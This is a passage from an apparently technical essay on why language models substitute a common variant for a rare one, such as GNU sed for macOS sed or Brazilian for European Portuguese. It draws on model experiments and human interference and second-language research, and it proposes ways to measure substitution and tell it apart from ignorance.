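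The 20M figure is a positive similarity, so on average ordinary text pushed the neurons slightly in the task's favor. Huang and colleagues instead interpret it as interference from random collisions between ordinary text and the task. The spacing test is better evidence that updates undo each other, because it measured a loss of performance. Neither test covers models of the size most people now use, since the largest model tested has fewer than five billion parameters.

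### From missing knowledge to substitution

This account explains knowledge gaps better than substitutions. In the simplified network, tasks share no features, each example is labeled with its task, and each task has its own output layer. The network can fail to learn the rare task, but it can't mistake it for the common one. The equivalent for sed would be a model that sent every Mac request to a component that handled only Macs. The invented tasks in the OLMo experiments have no close relative either, so a model that fails at them has no similar, more common task whose answer it could give instead.

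Real variants share most of their features. GNU sed and the Mac's sed, for example, use the same notation for replacing one letter with another. The mathematics also covers tasks that share a feature, because the feature's utilities in the two tasks add. Suppose GNU sed has a frequency of 0.92 and the Mac's sed 0.08, as in the example above. They share one feature of strength 1, and each also has its own feature of strength 1/4. The shared feature then has a utility of 0.92 + 0.08 = 1, the GNU feature 0.23 and the Mac feature 0.02.

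A network would then first learn what the versions of sed share, next the GNU form, and last the Mac form. Until it learned the Mac form, it would know enough about sed to answer a Mac user fluently but not correctly. Huang and colleagues don't make this argument, and nobody has tested it in their setting. If it holds, competition for neurons could produce knowledge gaps that look like override errors, but it would not explain errors by a model that has learned the rule.

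### Do larger models substitute more or less?

In overshadowing experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the relative hallucination rate rose with the logarithm of model size. Limited capacity therefore doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because larger models should then substitute less. The researchers suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and so absorb a rare statement into the common pattern it resembles.

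Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, a different group despite the shared surname, repeated much of this design but measured the error throughout training. The three sets of experiments differ in several ways:

| | Overshadowing law | Overshadowing over time | Rare tasks in OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 160M to 13B, several families | 70M to 2.8B, one family | 4M to 4B, one family |
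| Main training data | Statements made of random tokens | Statements made of random tokens | Ordinary text with an invented task mixed in |
| Similar common competitor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measure | How often the common answer replaces the rare one | The same, after every pass through the data | Loss on the task and accuracy on unseen examples |
| Effect of greater size | More errors | Errors start earlier and end earlier | Better learning of rare tasks |

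The difference in measures could explain part of the conflict. Suppose a small model answers 20% of rare prompts correctly, gives the common answer to 20% and gives an unrelated answer to the other 60%. A large model answers 55% correctly, gives the common answer to 40% and gives an unrelated answer to 5%. The large model has learned more about the rare variant, but it also substitutes the common answer more often because it has learned that answer well enough to give it in the wrong place.

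Studies of factual recall can miss this substitution because they count correct answers without recording which wrong answers the model gave. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a 2023 finding by Kandpal and colleagues that accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size within the BLOOM model family. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) relates recall to model size and topic frequency together. Both results are compatible with more substitution in larger models.

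The error rate may also depend on how far training has progressed. In experiments by Huang, Yan and colleagues, it often climbed to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to zero. Larger models reached the peak sooner, because they picked up the common pattern faster, but they also recovered sooner. A larger model could therefore look worse than a smaller one early in training and better later.

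They attribute the recovery to a shift in the loss. At first, most of the loss comes from the common statements, so training concentrates on those. Once the model has learned them, the rare statements make up more of the remaining loss and begin to shape the updates. This resembles how common-task updates fade in the simplified network, though here the rare statement has a direct competitor.

Timing can't be the whole explanation, however. Zhang and colleagues say they trained each model until it converged, and they still found more errors in larger models. But their fine-tuning runs differed in more than model size. They used 16 examples per update for the Pythia and Phi models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters, and one for GPT-J, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. A small Pythia model and Llama-2-7B therefore differ in size, model family and, by a wide margin, number of updates.

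The recovery is also limited evidence about real variants. With random tokens, a model can recover only by memorizing each rare pairing, and larger models have more capacity to memorize. The models also saw the same few million tokens many times. Huang, Yan and colleagues found that recovery took longer with more data, and they suggest that the enormous, varied corpora used to train real models may prolong the errors. This extrapolates far beyond their largest synthetic dataset, which had 26 million tokens.

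### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would vary model size, the similarity of the two variants and the frequency of the rare one in one set of experiments. Researchers could pretrain models of several sizes from one family on ordinary text mixed with two versions of modular addition, each with its own cue word. Both versions would use the same 100 tokens, but some tokens would have different values in the rare version. Changing five values would keep the versions similar, while changing all of them would leave little in common except the vocabulary. Because the task has 100 possible answers, a substitution would be easy to distinguish from a random mistake.

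To isolate the effect of the frequency ratio, researchers would have to vary it separately from the number of rare examples. Huang, Yan and colleagues kept the size of the dataset fixed, so raising the ratio from 5:1 to 100:1 also reduced the number of rare statements from about 72,000 to about 4,300. Overshadowing then ended sooner, probably because the model had fewer rare statements to memorize.

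Some training runs should include the rare variant without the common one. If a model learns the rare variant alone but fails when the common one is present, the common one is interfering. If it fails in both cases, it probably had too few examples or too little capacity. In every run, the researchers would track correct answers, substitutions and other errors throughout training.

If limited capacity is the main cause, larger models should make fewer substitutions by the end of training at every level of similarity. If Zhang and colleagues are right about compression, larger models should still make more substitutions between near neighbors at that point. If the two findings differ only because of timing, substitutions should peak and disappear earlier in larger models, so larger models should make more substitutions than smaller ones early in training and fewer later.

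### Where the competition takes place

These language models process text in layers. In each layer, *attention heads* carry information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward block of neurons transforms the information at each position. To give a Mac user the right command, the model has to bring the information in "macOS" to the position where it predicts the next part of the command.

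Huang, Yan and colleagues looked for this step in their synthetic experiments. They ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the distinguishing token and estimated how much each connection in the network favored the correct answer over the common one. They then removed the connections with low scores, which left a *circuit*, a small part of the network that largely determines this choice.

The prompts had five tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give 20% to the distinguishing token. Heads that gave it more than 20% appeared in the circuit as the error rate fell, and some of them disappeared as the rate rose. In one example, a head in layer 5 passed the information to that layer's feed-forward block, where the correct answer overtook the common one. This fits the idea that the model substitutes the common answer when it uses the distinguishing token too little, but the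 changes in attention could also result from better learning.

A second experiment more closely resembles an override error. Huang, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned a 410M-parameter model on invented facts, then searched for a circuit that favored the rare answer over the common one. In one case they present, the full model gave the common answer a probability of 92%. The pruned circuit gave it 2% and ranked the correct answer first, at 51%.

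The full model already ranked the correct answer second, at 7%, so it had probably learned something about the rare fact and failed to use it. But the search selected connections because they favored that answer. A similar search for an unrelated word would show whether pruning can produce almost any answer or only recover what the model has learned.

In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) looked for neurons that specialize in rare tokens in the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 and Pythia models. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activity and measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed. About 1% of the neurons had an unusually large influence, and they found no such group for common tokens. In an earlier paper, *Emergent Specialization* (2025), they found that this group formed gradually during training and that some of its neurons made rare tokens more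 likely while others made them less likely.

Liu and colleagues conclude that these neurons are spread through the layer and don't form a separate module. The evidence on attention supports this conclusion, since the heads distributed attention in much the same way for rare and common tokens, and removing any single head had little effect on the specialized neurons. The evidence on clustering is less clear. The specialized neurons were more clustered than randomly chosen ones in all five models, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

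These neurons probably don't determine which variant the model produces, because a rare variant often consists of common tokens. The empty quotes in the Mac's sed command are common in code, and both halves of *pequeno-almoço* are ordinary words in Brazil too. The combination of the form with its context is rare, and a study of rare tokens doesn't measure that.

A related theory concerns classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into fixed categories. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) analyzed a simplified model of classifiers after long training on classes of unequal size. They predicted, and then confirmed in experiments, that when the imbalance is large enough, the vectors that the last layer uses to recognize the rare classes become identical, so the network can no longer tell those classes apart. They call this effect *minority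 collapse*.

A language model's last layer is also a classifier, with tokens as its classes, but minority collapse is only a partial analogy for substitution. Minority collapse makes rare classes indistinguishable from one another, which would be like confusing FreeBSD's sed with OpenBSD's, whereas substitution replaces a rare variant with a common one. The tokens involved in a substitution also need not be rare.

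## What do human memory and second-language learning predict?

People make substitutions too. A Japanese driver in a German rental car may switch on the wipers instead of the indicator, because the two levers are swapped compared with Japanese cars. Psychologists and linguists have long studied when old knowledge helps or hinders a new task. Their findings suggest several predictions about language models, though few experiments on models test them directly.

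### Old and new memories

Memories can interfere with each other in two directions. In *retroactive interference*, new learning makes older material harder to recall, as when someone learns a new phone number and forgets the old one. In *proactive interference*, older material makes newer material harder to learn or recall, as when someone keeps writing the previous year in January.

In 1945, Benton Underwood had subjects learn a list of word pairs and try to recall it 25 minutes later. Some had learned two, four or six other lists beforehand, and some learned them afterwards. When the other lists paired the same cues with different responses, both earlier and later lists interfered with recall, and more lists caused more interference.

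Many experiments found that similar material interfered more than dissimilar material. But practicing the same thing twice is the extreme case of similarity, and it obviously helps. Charles Osgood addressed this puzzle in *The Similarity Paradox in Human Learning* (1949) by separating the similarity of the cues from the similarity of the responses. One experiment he used, by Bruce, taught people nonsense pairs such as *req–kiv* and then a changed version:

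| Second pair | Change from *req–kiv* | Effect of the first pair |
|---|---|---|
| *reb–kiv* | Similar cue, same response | Helps |
| *zaf–kiv* | Unrelated cue, same response | Helps less |
| *req–kib* | Same cue, very similar response | Helps slightly |
| *req–vor* | Same cue, unrelated response | Harms |

Osgood combined such results in a graph. Arnould's *transfer and retroaction surface* describes it as a three-dimensional plot of transfer and interference against cue similarity and response similarity. A more similar cue helps more when the response stays the same, but does more harm when the response changes to an unrelated one.

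By this account, knowing GNU sed should help a Mac user with most commands, because the same request usually has the same answer in both versions. It should hurt with in-place editing, where the answers differ. The two in-place commands look alike, as *kiv* and *kib* do, but a nearly correct command still fails.

Overall scores can hide this harm. Osgood describes a code-substitution experiment by Siipola in which earlier training gave people a small overall advantage, but they still made many intrusions, which are responses from the old code. Siipola concluded that general practice at the task had masked real interference. Training on Brazilian text could likewise make a language model better at European Portuguese overall while it still writes the Brazilian *café da manhã*.

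### Many facts about one thing

*Retrieval of Information from Long-Term Memory* (Anderson, 1983) describes John Anderson's 1974 experiments, which measured competition between facts that share a concept. Subjects memorized 26 sentences such as "A lawyer is in the park". Each person and each location appeared in one, two or three sentences. Anderson drilled the subjects until their recall was perfect, then showed them the sentences mixed with false ones that recombined the same people and places, and timed their answers.

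Subjects recognized a true sentence in 1.17 seconds on average when they knew one fact about the location and in 1.25 seconds when they knew three. They rejected a false sentence in 1.23 and 1.40 seconds, respectively. This slowdown is the *fan effect*, named after the links that fan out from a concept in memory. The subjects made few errors and usually corrected them at once.

Anderson explains the effect by supposing that a concept has a limited amount of activation, which its facts share in proportion to their strength. If strength is proportional to practice, a fact studied four times receives two-thirds of the activation when its only competitor has been studied twice, but one-third when the competitor has been studied eight times. Consistent with this, people in his laboratory's experiments recognized a fact more slowly when its competitor was stronger, even though they had studied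 the fact itself equally often. Relative strength in this explanation is close to a frequency ratio.

A language model does the same amount of computation for an easy token as for a hard one, so researchers look for the fan effect in its probabilities instead of its speed. Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, found the effect both for facts given in the prompt and for associations from pretraining. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), a larger fan mainly made false recombinations of studied facts seem more familiar, and did little to weaken the model's recognition of the facts themselves. Blends are a similar error, since they also recombine familiar pieces.

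### How a first language affects a second

In *Linguistics Across Cultures* (1957), Robert Lado proposed that learners find a second language easy where it resembles their first and hard where it differs. Teachers could therefore predict errors by comparing the two languages, a method called *contrastive analysis*. Japanese, for example, has no articles, and Japanese learners of English often leave them out, as in "I went to library", an example from *Dango* (Matta, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

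The method often predicted errors that learners didn't make and missed many that they did. English speakers learning French sometimes say *le chien a mangé les*, putting the pronoun after the verb as in "the dog ate them". French speakers learning English rarely make the opposite mistake, "the dog them ate". The two grammars differ in the same way whichever language is being learned, so comparing them can't explain why English speakers make this kind of error more often.

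Eric Kellerman argued in the late 1970s that whether learners transfer an expression from their first language depends on how similar they believe the two languages to be, and on whether that particular expression seems likely to carry over. He asked Dutch students which uses of the Dutch verb *breken* they could translate with "break". They readily accepted "he broke his leg" but often rejected "the underground resistance was broken", although both are correct English. They avoided a transfer that would have helped them because the less literal use seemed too Dutch to work in another language.

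James Flege found a case in which similarity makes learning harder. In a 1987 study, experienced American speakers of French pronounced the vowel in *tu*, which English lacks, much as French people do. They were less accurate with the vowel in *tous*, which they made too much like the one in "two". Flege proposed that learners treat a similar foreign sound as a version of one they already have, so they don't learn it separately, as they would a sound with no close match in their own language.

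The Competition Model, which Brian MacWhinney developed with Elizabeth Bates, treats understanding a sentence as a contest between cues. A cue's strength depends on its *availability*, or how often it is present, and its *reliability*, or how often it is right when present. English speakers rely on word order because the noun before the verb is nearly always the subject. In German, the form of the article can overrule word order, so *Den Mann beißt der Hund* means "the dog bites the man". An English speaker who relies on word order will think the man is biting the dog.

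Reliability in this sense depends on how common each variant is. In the earlier sed example, a mention of a Mac was 20 times more likely to appear with the Mac form than with the GNU form, but GNU passages were so common that only 29% of the passages mentioning a Mac used the Mac form.

### Four predictions

If language models behave like human learners in these respects, then:

- Close variants should produce more substitutions than distant ones.
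- The frequent variant should intrude on the rare one more than the reverse.
- More reliable cues should lead to fewer substitutions.
- Knowledge of the frequent variant should help wherever the two variants agree.

These are compatible, because a close relative can help with most of a language and cause trouble at a few points. *Neurocomputational Mechanisms of Syntactic Transfer in Bilingual Sentence Production* (2026) describes a similar pattern in bilingual speakers, whose well-established first-language structures are more likely to intrude when the two languages conflict or when they have not fully learned the second.

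There is some direct evidence that transfer in models resembles transfer in people. In *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading*, Issam, Winther and Frank (2026) trained small models, each on English and one other language, and used their probabilities to predict how long people from 12 language backgrounds would look at each word of an English text. When two bilingual models were included in the same analysis, the one that shared the reader's first language added significant information about total viewing time in 77% of comparisons, against 64% for the other. It had no advantage in predicting the length of the first glance, which mostly reflects recognition of the word itself. The study therefore supports a limited resemblance, in reading difficulty rather than in errors.

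### Where two languages agree

There is strong evidence that adding text from other languages helps a model learn a language, at least when that language has little text. Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained more than 10,000 small models covering 252 languages. They took languages with one million tokens of training text and added text from ten others. In the best case, adding ten similar languages helped as much as adding 33% more text in the target language, while adding ten dissimilar ones helped as much as adding 22% more. Similarity in grammar mattered most, and shared vocabulary added little.

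Even in that best case, 100 million tokens of text in similar languages helped only as much as about 330,000 tokens of the target language. The benefit disappeared for languages with plenty of text. For a language with a billion tokens, adding a billion tokens from other languages did as much harm as removing 63% of its own text, even in the largest models. The harm was greater in smaller models, which suggests that limited capacity caused it.

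Learning one language first can also speed up learning the next. *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models* (Oba, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) found that pretraining on a first language helped models learn English grammar faster, and that the size of the benefit depended on the first language. But in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025), speech models trained first on another language did worse in the second language than models trained only on the second.

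Even accidental similarities can be useful. *Pie* is a dessert in English and a foot in Spanish, so one might expect a model to do better with a separate token for each. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained models on English and one other language and varied which tokens the two languages shared. They then fine-tuned each model on an English reasoning task and tested it in the other language. The models' accuracy, in percent, was:

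| Tokens shared with English | Spanish | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| All that overlap | 74.6 | 61.3 |
| Only those with the most similar meanings | 74.0 | 61.1 |
| Only those with the least similar meanings | 74.6 | 49.4 |
| None | 42.7 | 32.9 |

The Arabic model without shared tokens did no better than guessing among the task's three possible answers. Sharing any tokens helped in all six language pairs, though shared meanings usually helped more.

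### Do closer variants interfere more?

Experiments on grammar seem to contradict this prediction. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained each model on one of 15 first languages and varied when they introduced English. They tested these bilingual models and monolingual English models on 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. They counted the pairs that only the bilingual model got right separately from the pairs that only the monolingual model got right. This avoids Siipola's problem, because gains on some pairs can't hide losses on others.

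The harm increased with the first language's grammatical distance from English. Among models that first saw English three-quarters of the way through training, the rank correlation between distance and harm was 0.74. A first language such as Japanese or Korean did more damage than German or Spanish. When both languages were present from the start, the correlation was 0.37 and not statistically significant.

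A larger survey found no simple relationship with closeness. Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Interference Matrix*, trained small encoders, which are models that fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, on every pairing of 83 languages. They defined the interference that language B causes in language A as:

interference = (loss on A alone − loss on A with B) / loss on A alone

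If adding B raises the loss on A from 2.0 to 2.2, the score is −0.1. Every score was negative except one, for Bosnian, which benefited slightly from Croatian. Languages that shared a script tended to interfere less with each other, but belonging to the same language family made no clear difference. The scores also showed no relationship with the similarity of the languages' *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text.

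That last result is weaker evidence against the prediction than it looks, because Alastruey and colleagues took the embeddings from two other models, both built to represent a sentence and its translation similarly. The measure therefore shows how well those models match translations and may not indicate much about which languages the small encoders confused. Kellerman's work suggests that the learner's own sense of similarity is what counts. For a model, the nearest equivalent would be how similar the two variants are in its own internal representations.

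A more basic problem with using either study to predict substitutions is that neither recorded whether a model gave the other language's answer. In the grammar test, the wrong choice was always an ungrammatical English sentence, so a model could not choose a correct German or Japanese one. The languages were also much further apart than the variants that cause substitutions. German was the closest to English among the 15, yet few people would mistake a German sentence for an English one. Flege's effect depends on a sound being close enough to a familiar one that the learner treats them as the same.

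The altered puzzles of Malek and colleagues come closer to a real test, since models made fewer errors once a puzzle stopped resembling the famous one. The results of Chang and colleagues also hint at an effect of similarity, since languages with plenty of text lost slightly more from similar neighbors than from dissimilar ones. Both tests are indirect, and settling the question would require counting substitutions between pairs of variants that range from nearly identical to clearly distinct.

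### Does the frequent variant win?

The best evidence that it does comes from the overshadowing experiments. Zhang and colleagues controlled the frequency ratio and found more substitutions as the ratio rose. Cross-lingual experiments give weaker support.

Issam, Semerci and colleagues placed a translation in the model's other language before each pair of English sentences. This is *priming*, a psychology technique that uses one sentence to influence how people handle the next. The translation changed the model's judgments more when the other language was dominant than when English was. But when they placed English translations before sentences in ten other languages, dominance made no significant difference. The effect of dominance may therefore depend partly on English, or on differences between the two tests.

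Unequal interference alone doesn't show that frequency is the cause. Alastruey and colleagues used the same number of sentences for every language and still found that the effect of one language on another often differed from the reverse effect. For instance, Welsh interfered little with other languages but was affected a good deal by them.

False friends, which are words spelled the same in two languages but with different meanings, show how frequency can carry over from one language to another. The Dutch word *brand*, for example, means "fire". People who speak both Dutch and English read false friends more slowly than other words, or at the same speed. Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, trained models on text that was 75% Dutch and 25% English. When the two languages shared one embedding for each false friend, the models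 predicted those words in Dutch sentences better than comparable Dutch words. Most of the advantage came from frequency, since the English uses of a word also made it more likely in Dutch.

The extra probability in this experiment went to a correct word, but in a substitution it could go to the wrong one. Both variants of Portuguese use the words in *café da manhã*, so the Brazilian uses could make the whole phrase more likely in European Portuguese too. The experiment doesn't show the predicted asymmetry, though, because the less common language influenced the more common one.

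### Do reliable cues prevent substitution?

Almost every word in ordinary bilingual text shows which language it is in, and models make good use of this very reliable cue. Škrjanec and colleagues found that their models largely kept Dutch and English apart, and that the languages affected each other mainly where they shared an embedding.

Context can also correct a misleading overlap. When Kallini and colleagues let English and Spanish, or English and German, share only tokens with different meanings, the models didn't represent those tokens as more alike across the two languages than tokens with the same meaning. When they paired English with Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili, the models did, as though sharing a form had made the meanings more similar. Kallini and colleagues suggest that text in a distant language provides less context to counteract the false link. The priming experiments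 also suggest that context matters, because in many cases a sentence in the wrong language made the models' judgments of English less accurate.

A phrase such as "on macOS" is a much weaker cue than a whole paragraph of Dutch. It may appear only once, far from the command it should affect, and that command is sometimes wrong for macOS. A proper test would need to vary a cue's reliability while holding the frequency ratio fixed, which none of these studies did.

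Such a test would also have to look for more than a drop in substitutions, because any good statistical predictor should make fewer errors when a cue is more reliable, whether or not it resembles a person. The Competition Model also predicts that learners bring their old cue strengths with them, as English speakers do with German word order. Most sed commands work on all operating systems, so much of the text about sed is correct whichever system it mentions. A model might therefore learn that the operating system rarely matters and give it too little weight when it does. Researchers could test this by training models on two variants that agree on either 50% or 95% of requests. If the human pattern holds, models from the 95% condition should ignore the cue more often on requests where the variants differ, even if both conditions include the same number of these conflicting examples.

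### Where the analogy fails

Most people master a first language before they begin a second, but pretraining usually mixes its data, so the model trains on both variants throughout. When Issam, Semerci and colleagues kept the proportions of the two languages unchanged but mixed them from the start, both helpful and harmful transfer fell, and harmful transfer fell more. Some of the interference in their main experiments therefore came from the order of training, not the imbalance.

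*Dango* shows how much work it takes to give a model a language history like a human learner's. Matta and colleagues wanted a model that knew only Japanese before it learned English, but a supposedly Japanese web corpus contained enough English to teach a model a good deal of English grammar. They filtered the corpus, pretrained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and then fine-tuned it on about 9,000 short English lessons. Its English resembled that of Japanese learners more closely than the English of models trained on unfiltered or multilingual text did. The comparison covered seven features, including verb agreement and tense, but not articles, so it didn't test for errors like "I went to library".

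Sequential training also makes networks forget far more severely than people do. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that included a 1, such as 4 + 1, until it got them all right. They then trained it only on sums that included a 2, and it quickly lost the first set. They called this *catastrophic interference*. They also simulated an experiment in which Barnes and Underwood had taught people a list of word pairs and then a second list with the same cues and new responses. After long practice on the second list, people could still recall about half of the first, while the network lost nearly all of it.

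Gradient interference can also occur in mixed training, but there the rare examples keep recurring, which can undo some of the damage. In the speech experiments, for example, models that switched late to training on only the second language tended to forget the first, while models that continued training on both did not.

Catastrophic interference is therefore a better guide to fine-tuning than to pretraining. A company that fine-tunes a coding model only on Linux examples could erase Mac commands the model had already learned, and the resulting errors would look the same as substitutions that began in pretraining.

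## How can substitution be measured and told apart from ignorance?

To measure substitution, researchers need questions whose correct answer differs between variants, and a record of which wrong answer the model gave. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't include that record. To rule out ignorance, they also need to test whether the model has learned the rare variant's rule. The same method suits commands, dialects and laws, but sed is a convenient example because a computer can check the answers.

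### Matched items

Each item is a task that both variants can do, but in different ways, such as editing a file in place without a backup. The tester writes one answer for macOS and one for Linux, then runs each answer on both systems. Each should work on its own system and fail on the other.

A model may still give a portable answer, such as making a backup and then deleting it. An item that gets many such answers is a poor test of substitution.

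The tester also has to check the edited file, because a command can fail without reporting an error. In tests of shell commands by Li and colleagues, between 23.4% and 47.0% of failed runs still returned a success code. They compared the final files with the required result, and their checks rejected all 197 results they had deliberately damaged to test them. In law and medicine, an answer can't be tested by running it, so a practitioner has to write both answers from a dated statute or guideline.

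### Four levels of cue

The tester gives the model every task at four levels of cue, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

| Cue | Wording added to the task | What a GNU answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | None | The model assumes Linux by default |
| Indirect | "The file is on my MacBook." | The model gave a hint too little weight |
| Stated | "Use the sed that comes with macOS." | An override error or a knowledge gap |
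| Stated, with the rule | The same, plus "Its `-i` option needs a separate suffix, and an empty one means no backup." | The model failed to apply a rule in the prompt |

The rule should be stated in general terms, because a model could copy a finished command. The tester then repeats the tasks with Linux cues to see how often the model makes the opposite mistake. With no cue, the Mac and Linux prompts are identical, so one set of answers serves for both. Some answers may ask which system the user has, which is sensible and needs its own category.

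### Sorting the answers

Running each answer on both systems sorts most of them. For a Mac item, an answer that works on macOS is correct, and one that fails there but works with GNU sed is the dominant neighbor's answer. If an answer fails on both, a person has to decide whether it is a blend or some other error, such as a command in GNU form that swaps the wrong letters.

Refusals also count as "other" and stay in the total. If they were dropped, a model that refused half the Mac items would appear to substitute twice as often as it did. The tester should settle these rules before seeing any answers.

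### The measures, with invented numbers

Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks with the variant stated, once for BSD (the Mac's sed) and once for GNU. These results are invented:

| Items | Correct | Other variant's answer | Blend | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 BSD | 120 | 60 | 8 | 12 |
| 200 GNU | 190 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

Four measures follow:

- Substitution rate: 60/200 = 30%
- Reverse rate, the share of GNU items that received the BSD answer: 4/200 = 2%
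- Asymmetry: 30% − 2% = 28 percentage points
- Substitutions as a share of BSD errors: 60/(60 + 8 + 12) = 75%

Zhang and colleagues call the substitution rate HR. Dividing it by the 95% accuracy on GNU items gives their relative rate, R, of about 0.32.

The GNU answer accounts for 75% of the BSD errors, whereas ignorance would produce scattered errors. This share isn't enough on its own, because a model with only five BSD errors, four of them GNU answers, would have a higher share (80%) but a substitution rate of just 2%. The asymmetry shows that the model doesn't simply mix up the two systems, since it would then err about equally in both directions. It doesn't prove that frequency is the cause, because the BSD form could be harder to produce for some other reason.

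The 95% Wilson score interval for the substitution rate is about 24% to 37%. Because the same tasks appear in both rows, the tester can also compare the rows task by task. If no task received the wrong variant's answer in both directions, the Bonett–Price interval for the asymmetry is about 21 to 35 points. Arawjo (2026) recommends this method for matched yes-or-no results in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, after comparing methods in simulations.

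### Did the model know the rule?

In a recognition test, the model chooses an answer instead of writing one. It is given the BSD and GNU commands for a task in random order and picks the one that works on macOS. The tester should include the items the model originally got right, because a low score on those would mean the test detects knowledge poorly.

Suppose the model picks the right command for 45 of the 60 items on which it substituted. Guessing would get about 30 right, and would get at least 45 right less than once in 5,000 attempts. So ignorance can't explain all the substitutions. On many of these items, the model had learned something that distinguishes the two forms but didn't use it when writing the command.

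Some of the 45 correct choices may be lucky guesses. If the model guesses evenly whenever it doesn't know the rule, it most likely knew 30 items and guessed 15 of the other 30 correctly. If it instead picks the familiar GNU command whenever it doesn't know, it knew all 45. Even then, it may have recognized the right command without being able to recall the rule unaided. The 15 wrong choices may not all be knowledge gaps, because the preference that caused the substitution can also affect the choice between two commands.

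A more sensitive test recreates the context in which the fact first appeared in the model's training. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the original passage up to the point where the answer appeared. They counted a fact as encoded, meaning stored in the model, if the model completed the passage, or answered a question placed at its end, in most of eight attempts. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in different wordings and in both directions. For the Oasis fact, the two questions are where the band first played and which band first played at that club.

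The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they couldn't reliably recall roughly a quarter to a third of all facts. The problem with rare facts, those from the least-viewed fifth of the pages, was mostly recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of rare facts and 99.5% of popular ones, those from the most-viewed fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones it had encoded. When models trained to reason did so, they recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly, but no more than about 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

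A wrong answer about something rare is therefore weak evidence of ignorance, at least for facts prominent enough to be in Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues didn't record whether the wrong answers came from a similar, more common fact, so they measured failed recall in general rather than substitution. A tester could easily adapt their method by giving the model Apple's manual page up to the description of `-i` and checking whether it completes the rule.

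Asking the model directly what it knows is less reliable. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) points out that the question "Is this sentence grammatical?" also tests whether the model understands the word "grammatical", so the answers underestimate what the model has learned about grammar.

Suppose that stating the rule in the prompt reduces the 60 substitutions to 10. Those 10 can't result from a missing rule, because the prompt supplied it. The 50 that disappeared are ambiguous, because the added sentence both supplies knowledge and strengthens the cue. Only the recognition and completion tests can help separate these effects.

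### A control for similarity

A model asked about BSD sed might give GNU answers because the two tools are similar, rather than because GNU sed is more common. Testing this requires a third variant that is at least as similar to BSD sed as GNU sed is but isn't dominant, and test items on which all three differ.

For example, the emergency number is 111 in New Zealand, 911 in the United States and 000 in Australia. Australian institutions resemble New Zealand's at least as closely as American ones do. Suppose a model answers 100 such questions about New Zealand, giving the American answer 25 times and the Australian answer twice. Similarity alone would not explain that difference. If it gave the Australian answer 20 times, the model would seem to confuse similar countries in general, and the dominance of the United States would explain much less.

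### Probabilities on matched sentences

Counting a model's answers can miss a change in their probabilities. If the probability of the GNU command falls from 95% to 55%, greedy decoding still produces it every time. A tester with access to the probabilities can measure the change directly.

The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. For two commands that could follow the same prompt, the *preference margin* is:

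margin = log P(GNU command | prompt) − log P(BSD command | prompt)

The margin is the natural logarithm of the odds. In the earlier example, a cue reduced the odds of the GNU form from 50:1 to 2.5:1, which lowered the margin from 3.9 to 0.9. In their 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues used a similar comparison to predict errors before the model answered. They removed a condition from the prompt, and if the probabilities hardly changed, they treated that condition as overshadowed.

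The two texts have to carry the same message and differ only in the words that distinguish the variants. In an example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the correct "The moons emerge", because people usually write about one moon. Similarly, a sentence about breakfast in São Paulo may be more probable than one about breakfast in Lisbon for reasons unrelated to the dialect.

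Comparing closely matched sentences removes much of this problem. In *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, White and Arase took pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and replaced ordinary words with rarer ones, such as "man" with "procurator". The sentences became much less probable, but the average margin between the two sentences in a pair hardly changed.

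A correct answer may also have several spellings. On a Mac, `-i ''` and `-i ""` mean the same thing. If a model gives these two spellings probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25, and gives the GNU form 0.40, the GNU form is the most probable single answer even though the correct spellings total 0.60. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) warns that this competition between surface forms can make simple comparisons misleading.

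Tokenization, the way a model's software divides text into tokens, can distort the margin too. Common methods rank candidate tokens and keep only those above an arbitrary cutoff. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) compared strings just above and just below that cutoff, and estimated that a string is more probable when it is a single token instead of two. The effect was up to 17-fold in small models and about 2.7-fold in models with 850 million parameters. If *autocarro*, the European Portuguese word for "bus", takes more tokens than the Brazilian *ônibus*, part of the margin may be due to tokenization rather than dialect.

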